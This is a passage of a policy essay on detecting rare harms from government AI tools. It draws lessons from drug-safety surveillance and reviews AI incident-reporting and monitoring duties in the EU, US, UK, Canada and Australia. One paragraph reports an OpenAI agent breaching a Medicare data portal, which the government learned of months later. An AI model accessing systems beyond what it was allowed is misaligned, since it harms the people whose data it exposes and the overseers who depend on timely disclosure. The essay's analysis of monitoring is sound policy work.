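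Reports are generally best for detecting distinctive events with a low base rate, and trials for detecting increases in common ones. The record of drug withdrawals supports this. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, found that the evidence for 72% of withdrawals consisted of anecdotal reports, and that the most common reason for withdrawal was liver damage. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* examined 95 products that regulators or manufacturers had withdrawn because of deaths, and found that only eight of those decisions were based on randomised comparisons.

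These figures show what prompted people to act, which may differ from the harm the drugs actually caused. Some of the drugs may have been harmless, since regulators often act before they have proof. A drug that slightly raised the rate of heart attacks would not be on either list if nobody noticed the increase.

The two cases also fit the lesson less neatly than the table suggests. The trials gave the first hint that RotaShield might cause bowel obstructions, which is why people were looking for them in the reports. An early trial of rofecoxib found the harm, but experts misread the result. Health records could have supported the correct reading years before the placebo trial did. In both cases the evidence was strongest when researchers used one method to follow up a suspicion from another.

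A single complaint reveals little about what caused a common harm. If a welfare department's tool raises evictions among claimants by 10%, the formula implies that only one eviction in 11 is due to the tool.

### Whether trials and observational studies agree about harm

In both cases researchers relied partly on observational studies, in which nobody randomises who gets the treatment. These studies can be much larger than trials, but researchers may mistake other differences between people who do and don't get the treatment for its effect.

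Golder, Loke and Bland (2011), in *Meta-analyses of Adverse Effects Data Derived from Randomised Controlled Trials*, found 58 comparisons in which reviewers had estimated the same adverse effect from both randomised trials and observational studies. For each comparison, they divided the odds ratio from the trials by the one from the observational studies, so a result of 1 would mean perfect agreement. The average was 1.03, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 1.15.

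So observational studies do not seem to exaggerate or understate harm on average. But in 21 of the 58 comparisons, trials and observational studies disagreed about whether there was a significant effect. In one of these, they found opposite effects, with trials finding that menopausal hormone therapy increased breast cancer and observational studies finding that it reduced it. In 23 of the 37 comparisons that agreed, neither kind of study found a significant difference, which can also happen when both are too small to detect one.

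Dai, Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues (2023), in *An empirical comparison of the harmful effects for randomized controlled trials*, paired 119 trials with observational studies of similar size and again found close agreement on average. But their figures imply that the two estimates differed by a factor of more than three in about a third of pairs. Much of this variation must be chance, because two-thirds of the pairs involved studies with 200 participants or fewer. Studies that small provide no evidence about how well either method measures a harm that affects one person in 10,000.

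The pattern is similar for drug effects in general. In *Treatment Effects in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies of Pharmacological Interventions*, Salcher-Konrad, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of study on 346 questions and found no strong evidence of a consistent bias. But in 35% of the questions, one kind gave an odds ratio at least twice as large as the other. An error of that size matters a great deal if the department wants to know whether its tool has doubled the rate of wrongful accusations.

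### How much harm drug trials can detect

Most medicines reach the market after trials far smaller than RotaShield's. According to *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines*, international guidelines recommend studying medicines for long-term use in a total of 1,000 to 1,500 patients, including at least 100 treated for a year. About a fifth of such medicines approved in the European Union did not meet these minimums.

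If none of 1,500 patients has a given side effect, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the risk is no higher than about one in 500. If only 100 of them are treated for a year, the risk of a harm that takes a year to appear could still be as high as 3%, even if none of them has it. Patients on rofecoxib had to be followed for more than a year for its harm to appear.

Researchers often overstate what their trials can show about harms. *Analysis and reporting of adverse events in randomised controlled trials* describes a trial of 171 patients in which researchers reported no significant increase in adverse events. Their test had a 13% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one they observed, and the results were compatible with anything from a fall of 17 percentage points in adverse events to a rise of nearly seven.

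Trials of government AI are not especially small by these standards. The child-protection trial in Colorado had 2,583 children in the group with the tool, more than the guidelines require for a new medicine. Drug regulators, however, do not expect trials to find rare harms, and rely on surveillance after approval to look for them.

### Where the comparison with government AI breaks down

Drug surveillance works partly because a drug stays the same. Every report about RotaShield concerned the same product, so investigators could add together 15 reports from seven states. If the manufacturer had changed the formula every month, they would have had about two reports per formula and no way to know whether to combine them. Government departments have the same problem when suppliers keep updating a model.

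Investigators also knew exactly when each infant had received the vaccine, so they could see that the cases clustered in the first week afterwards. Parents remember a vaccination and doctors record it, but exposure to a government tool may be hidden even from a national statistics office, as it was from CBS in the Netherlands.

A department can fix this by keeping better records, but making the harm recognisable is harder. X-rays or scans confirmed the obstruction in all 15 infants, and the vaccine had no influence on what the doctors saw. A wrongful fraud finding looks the same in the files as a correct one, so somebody has to reopen the case to discover the error.

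The reassuring results on observational studies may not carry over to AI in government either. Golder and colleagues mention an argument for why such studies can measure side effects fairly well. A doctor who doesn't know that a pill causes blood clots will not prescribe or avoid it based on a patient's risk of clots, so patients who take it should be at roughly the same risk as those who don't. A child-protection score, by contrast, is meant to pick out children who are likely to come to harm, so children with high scores would fare worse than others even if the score had no effect. The argument applies better when a department switches on a tool in some offices for reasons unrelated to their claimants, such as the age of their computers.

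### What is easier with software

Other differences favour the department. It can tell from its logs exactly when officials used a tool, whereas drug researchers have to infer use from prescriptions, which do not prove that the patient took the pills.

A department can also run old cases through the system again. Medicine has no equivalent, because nobody can give the same infant both the vaccine and a placebo. Suppose the department runs last year's million claims through a new version before release. The two versions disagree on 2,000 claims, and in 100 of these only the new version falsely accuses the family. Staff who read a random 200 of the 2,000 should find about ten of these false accusations, whereas a random audit of 1,000 of the million claims would probably find none.

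Replay can also show what caused an individual error. If engineers suspect that the tool confused two people with the same name, they can separate the records, rerun the claim and see whether the fraud flag disappears. Doctors could say only that the vaccine had very probably caused a particular infant's obstruction.

Comparing versions has serious limits, though. It does not reveal an error that both versions make, such as misreading irregular wages. It also works only if the department kept the data as they stood on the day of the decision and the supplier still offers the old model. A language model may answer differently each time, so one run is not enough. Most importantly, only the software's part can be repeated, so the comparison cannot show what an official would have done with a different flag, or whether the family would have kept its home.

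Withdrawal is also faster than in medicine. A department can switch off a tool within hours, either entirely or only for the kind of claim that raised the alarm. It could also switch the tool off for a random half of those claims, which would test the suspicion in a trial while protecting some of the people at risk. Leaving it on for the other half is defensible when the evidence is weak and the possible harm is reversible. If the tool may be causing children to be wrongly removed from home, it should be off for everyone.

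Being technically able to stop quickly would not have helped much with rofecoxib, which stayed on sale for four years after the first trial evidence because people explained that evidence away. The Australian government could have stopped Robodebt's computer at any time, but did not. Stopping quickly also depends on being able to manage without the product or system. CDC could pause RotaShield with little harm because rotavirus was out of season in most of the country, but a department that has dismissed the staff who used to check claims by hand may be unable to pause at all.

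## Monitoring and reporting duties after deployment

A department can switch off a failing tool within hours, but only after somebody notices the failure. Some governments now require suppliers or departments to look for failures and report them. The most detailed rules are in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, whose strictest requirements apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including systems that help public authorities grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim essential benefits, so the welfare department's fraud tool would probably be high-risk. The list does not mention child-protection scores by name.

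### Who has to watch under the EU's AI Act

The Act divides monitoring and reporting duties between the "provider", who develops a system or sells it under its own name, and the "deployer", who uses it. In the running example, these are the supplier and the department. A department that builds its own tool is both, so it has to report on its own conduct.

*Article 72*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires suppliers to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. This is active surveillance, but its purpose is to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements, such as those on accuracy and human oversight. Suppliers do not have to find out what happened to the people the system handled. The Act mentions data that deployers "may" provide, and a supplier without the department's records would see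 the fraud scores but not the evictions. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the Act also doesn't specify a method of analysis. A supplier could probably comply by calculating average accuracy once a month.

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the department must monitor the tool on the basis of the supplier's instructions, which gives the supplier considerable influence over what the department looks for. If the department has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when officials use it as instructed, it must also tell the supplier and the regulator and suspend the tool. This rule is the most useful for rare harms because the department must act on a suspicion, without waiting for proof.

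The department must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or support decisions about them. That should help victims recognise what to complain about.

The rule on logs is weaker, requiring departments to keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and for at least six months. If a tool stops a family's payments and the family is evicted eight months later, the department may already have deleted the relevant logs. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials had to reconstruct events that were up to 18 years old. Departments can keep logs for longer, although data-protection law may limit how long.

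Neither the supplier's monitoring nor the department's covers the sensitive operational data of police forces. But police who use face recognition to identify people in recorded footage must document each use and send annual reports to two regulators. These reports could show how many searches the police make, which nobody knows for the United States as a whole. Of these duties, only this one comes close to counting exposure, but the police don't have to publish the reports.

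These duties would probably not have applied to Robodebt or MiDAS. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs (quoted on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* page), whereas Robodebt and MiDAS only applied fixed rules. Some expert systems do count as AI under the Act, so the boundary will be disputed, but a department could do a great deal of damage with a simple formula and have no duties under the Act.

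### What counts as a serious incident

Suppliers must report serious incidents to the regulator of the country where they happened. The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists a usual deadline of 15 days after the supplier or the department becomes aware of the incident. The deadline is 10 days if somebody has died, and two days for an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects several member states. A supplier that doesn't yet have all the facts can send an incomplete report and finish it later. The regulator then has seven days to take appropriate measures.

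The Act recognises four kinds of serious incident:

- death or serious harm to somebody's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- infringement of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) would limit the fundamental rights category to infringements that significantly interfere with people's rights "on a large scale". Its examples include a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity or gender. This reading would exclude most rare harms, such as a false fraud accusation, from the category that seems to fit them best. It would exclude the wrongful removal of one child from home because that harm, though extremely severe, isn't large-scale.

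Some victims would qualify under another heading. The draft counts a hospital stay as serious harm to health, along with psychological illness that prevents day-to-day functioning, and the Act covers harm that a system causes indirectly. If a falsely accused mother goes to hospital with severe depression, the supplier may have to report it. Financial ruin is harder to classify. The draft's criteria for property loss include the effect on a person's livelihood, but also whether the property is still usable and whether the damage exceeds 5% of the purchase price. Those last two criteria are easier to apply to physical goods than to a missing benefit payment.

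Suppose the fraud tool ruins 100 families a year, spread evenly across the months. If five of them complain, and one of those five includes someone who needed hospital treatment, the regulator may receive only one report. If a faulty update instead ruins 2,000 families within a few weeks, that is probably a large-scale infringement, which the supplier would have to report. The draft guidance would therefore work much better for a single fault that harms many families at once than for harm scattered over the year.

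The Act also helps with shared failures by protecting the evidence. A supplier investigating an incident must inform the regulator before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the incident's causes. The European Commission includes software updates and changes to log files among the alterations to consider. When suppliers replace models every month, this rule could preserve the version that engineers need to rerun the affected claims.

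The threshold may still change. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) noted that it is difficult to apply uniformly. The Act required the Commission to issue its guidance by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published a draft that September. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, still listed it as a draft after lawmakers amended the Act in July 2026.

### Harms that no single case can prove

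A supplier must report the incident once it has established that its system caused it, or that there is a "reasonable likelihood" that it did. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk and a doctor then misses an illness. By the same reasoning, a misleadingly low risk score could count as a cause if social workers relied on it and a child was injured.

However, the draft excludes incidents caused by unexpected user errors. If an official accepted a fraud flag without opening the file, the supplier could blame the official. The department could reply that busy officials predictably trust such flags. Both might be right, and the family's case could go unreported while they argued.

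A more basic problem arises when the harm was already common. If the tool causes only one eviction in 11, as in the earlier example, a supplier could examine each case separately, conclude every time that the tool was probably not the cause, and report nothing, even if the tool had caused dozens of evictions. If regulators took "reasonable likelihood" to mean "more likely than not", a typical case would qualify only when the tool more than doubled the risk. By that standard, a typical heart attack or stroke in someone taking the painkiller rofecoxib, which nearly doubled the risk of both, would not have qualified.

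EU law on medical devices partly addresses harms that cannot be proven from any single case. Manufacturers must report a statistically significant increase in the frequency of certain incidents that are not individually serious. Article 73 of the AI Act has no such rule. A duty to report an unexplained rise in severe outcomes, together with the number of claims handled, would cover such harms, including evictions.

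### Who sees the reports

National regulators must immediately notify the Commission of every serious incident. Suppliers that build a tool on their own general-purpose model will usually report to the Commission's AI Office, which passes the information to a national regulator. The Commission could therefore notice if the same supplier's tool failed in several countries. But according to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has to consolidate the reports or share them with the public.

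People who have been harmed cannot file a serious-incident report. They can complain to a regulator that somebody has broken the Act, and the AI Office can use its powers in response, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the amending law, *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). This is more useful to a campaign group with a lawyer than to a claimant who knows that a payment stopped but not which article the supplier infringed. The AI Office must publish its decisions when it finds an infringement or accepts binding commitments from a company. Researchers will be able to read these decisions, but not about the larger number of incidents that led to no decision.

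### When the EU duties begin

The EU's rules for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from August 2026. Amendments that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The postponement covers the department's duties to monitor systems, suspend their use and keep logs.

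It does not expressly cover Articles 72 and 73, which are in a different chapter. The Future of Life Institute says Article 73 starts to apply on 2 August 2026. However, the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply to a benefits tool until December 2027, so the duty to report its failures probably has little effect before then.

Systems already in use have longer to comply. If a department starts using a fraud tool in November 2027, the department and the supplier have until 2 August 2030, unless the design changes significantly before then. With monthly updates, the tool could have about 33 versions by that date. Whether those updates amount to a significant design change could matter more than any incident-reporting deadline.

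Public bodies will also have to register their use of most Annex III systems in an EU database before they start, according to the law firm Steptoe. The database will make it easier to find out which departments share a supplier, but it won't show how many people each system has been used on.

### United States

The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the rules for federal agencies. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. OMB gave agencies a year to introduce minimum practices for these systems and told them to stop using any that did not comply.

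An agency must test a high-impact system and write an impact assessment before using it. The assessment covers the system's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its potential effects on people, its costs, and the arrangements for reassessing it. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it for adverse effects and for changes in the software or the setting. It must also offer people human review and a chance to appeal where appropriate, and it must seek feedback from users and the public.

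These duties fall on the agency, which is better placed than a supplier to know what happened to claimants. But OMB does not say how many decisions an agency should review or which outcomes it should count. By the rule of three, an agency that reopened 100 random decisions a month and found no severe errors in a year could still be making as many as 25 per 10,000 decisions.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing and notify OMB, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the officer certifies and tracks them. An agency could therefore run a randomised trial of a new tool as a pilot, without the monitoring that might catch harms too rare for the trial to detect.

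The memorandum does not bind states, counties or local police, so it would not cover Michigan's unemployment agency, the Colorado child-protection authorities or the Detroit police. California and New York have passed laws on reporting AI incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues explain that these apply to a handful of leading AI developers and cover catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. These laws would not require an agency to report a wrongful fraud finding.

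An earlier audit gives some reason to doubt that agencies will keep thorough records. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 20 agencies' lists of their AI uses and found incomplete or inaccurate information in 15. The audit predates M-25-21, so it does not measure compliance with the current rules, but an agency that cannot list its systems accurately is unlikely to monitor all of them.

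### United Kingdom, Canada and Australia

These three countries rely on instructions to their own departments. Mengesha and colleagues found that, as of May 2026, only the EU, California and New York required anyone to report AI incidents as such.

Government policy, rather than statute, requires British central departments to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or deals with the public directly. Each record describes how the tool works, how officials use it, what risks the department has identified and how people can appeal. It does not have to include how many people were affected or how many decisions later proved wrong. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records by that January. The government's guidance on evaluating AI recommends monitoring but does not require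 it.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement on AI called the "Manchester Compact". It would include the disclosure of risks and incidents, human oversight and independent checks. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the plan, which Britain intends to pursue while it chairs the G20 in 2027. The compact's value for detecting rare harms would depend on whether governments agreed to disclose both the failures of their own AI systems and how often they use those systems.

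Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making binds most federal departments, but not provinces. Unlike the EU's Act, it clearly covers rule-based systems, so it would apply to a federal equivalent of Robodebt. Before launching a system, a department must complete and publish an impact assessment, which places the system on one of four levels, ranging from brief and reversible effects to perpetual and irreversible ones. The department must then check outcomes on a regular schedule for unintended effects, tell people how to challenge a decision, and publish information on how well the system meets its objectives.

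Requiring regular checks of outcomes is a good rule, and asking about irreversibility directs attention to the right kind of harm. But the assessment records what officials expect before launch. If nobody foresees that the system will confuse people with similar names, it may be assigned too low a level and receive less scrutiny.

Australia's policy on the responsible use of AI in government binds most central agencies but, like the British one, is not a statute. It requires them to publish statements about how they use AI. A revised version, in effect since December 2025, also requires them to keep internal registers of AI uses and assess the impact of some of those uses, with staggered deadlines. An internal register can help an agency investigate a complaint, but outsiders can't use it to look for a pattern.

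| | Force | Who must notice harm | Are exposed cases counted? | Can affected people report? | What is published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Law, mostly from December 2027 | Supplier and department | Not generally; police report on some face recognition | They can complain that somebody broke the Act | Most systems in use and some enforcement decisions, but not incidents |
| US federal agencies | Binding executive policy | Agency | Not required | Through appeals and feedback | Lists of AI uses and summaries of waivers |
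| UK central government | Mandatory policy, not statute | Nobody named in the transparency standard | Not required | Through ordinary complaints and appeals | Records of tools |
| Canada's federal government | Binding directive | Department | Not required | Through appeals and other recourse | Impact assessments and information on effectiveness |
| Australia's central government | Mandatory policy, not statute | Agency | Not required | Through ordinary complaints and appeals | Statements on the use of AI |

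The most serious gap is the fourth column, the number of cases handled, because nobody can calculate a rate of harm from the reports without it. Departments could supply this number with almost no extra work, because their computers already record it.

### What organisations do in practice

Health care has had such duties for longer, with discouraging results. The US Food and Drug Administration emphasises statistically valid monitoring of medical software in use, but the review mentioned earlier found that only 9% of registered AI health tools had a surveillance plan. Even where monitoring takes place, Dolin and colleagues describe it as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and warn that patients may suffer significant harm before clinicians notice a decline in performance.

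Governments can also learn about incidents months after they happen. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

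The agent belonged to OpenAI, not a government, so Australia's policy on how agencies use AI did not govern it. The incident would not fit easily under Article 73 in Europe either, because that article concerns high-risk systems, but the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The case is still relevant to departments that rent their tools, since they too may depend on somebody else to tell them about a failure. The EU's 15-day limit would shorten such a delay only if the company noticed the incident promptly, because the period starts when the supplier or the department becomes aware of it.

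### The case against heavier duties

More monitoring costs money that a department could spend on processing claims or correcting known errors. EU lawmakers gave cost as one reason for the postponement. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that compliance had become more burdensome than expected because technical standards and national regulators were not ready.

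The lawmakers also dropped a compulsory template for monitoring plans, so that suppliers could adapt the plans to their own organisations. The Commission must offer a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. This flexibility will save suppliers some work, but it makes rare harms harder to detect. If one supplier counts wrongful accusations and another counts overturned decisions, nobody can add their figures together, and each supplier may have too few cases to find a pattern alone.

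Regulators can also receive too many reports. Suppose the welfare department had to report every decision it overturned. If it overturned 1% of a million decisions a year, it would send 10,000 reports. At two hours each, reading them would take about 12 full-time staff. If 100 of the reports concerned ruined families, the staff would read an average of 100 reports to find each one. The European Commission defends its narrow reading of "serious" by saying that regulators would otherwise receive information that requires no action.

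Penalties can make this worse by encouraging defensive reporting. If a report costs a supplier €500 and it expects a €1 million fine for withholding a serious incident, it saves money on average by reporting any incident with more than a one in 2,000 chance of being serious. The regulator then receives many trivial reports, written mainly to protect the supplier.

A duty to report known harms can also discourage departments from looking for them. A department that reopens 1,000 random files may find harms it must report, and so appear less safe than one that never looks and has nothing to report. Heavier penalties for failing to report would make departments more reluctant to look, unless the law also required a minimum amount of checking.

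These objections are strong against a duty to report every error individually, but much weaker against a duty to count errors. A department could send its regulator a short monthly table showing the number of claims each version of the tool handled, the number of decisions reopened at random, and the number of severe errors found among them. It would have to write a full report only for a death, a child wrongly removed from home or a similarly grave event. Twelve tables a year would not overwhelm the department or the regulator, and a department that had reopened no decisions would have to disclose that by entering a zero.
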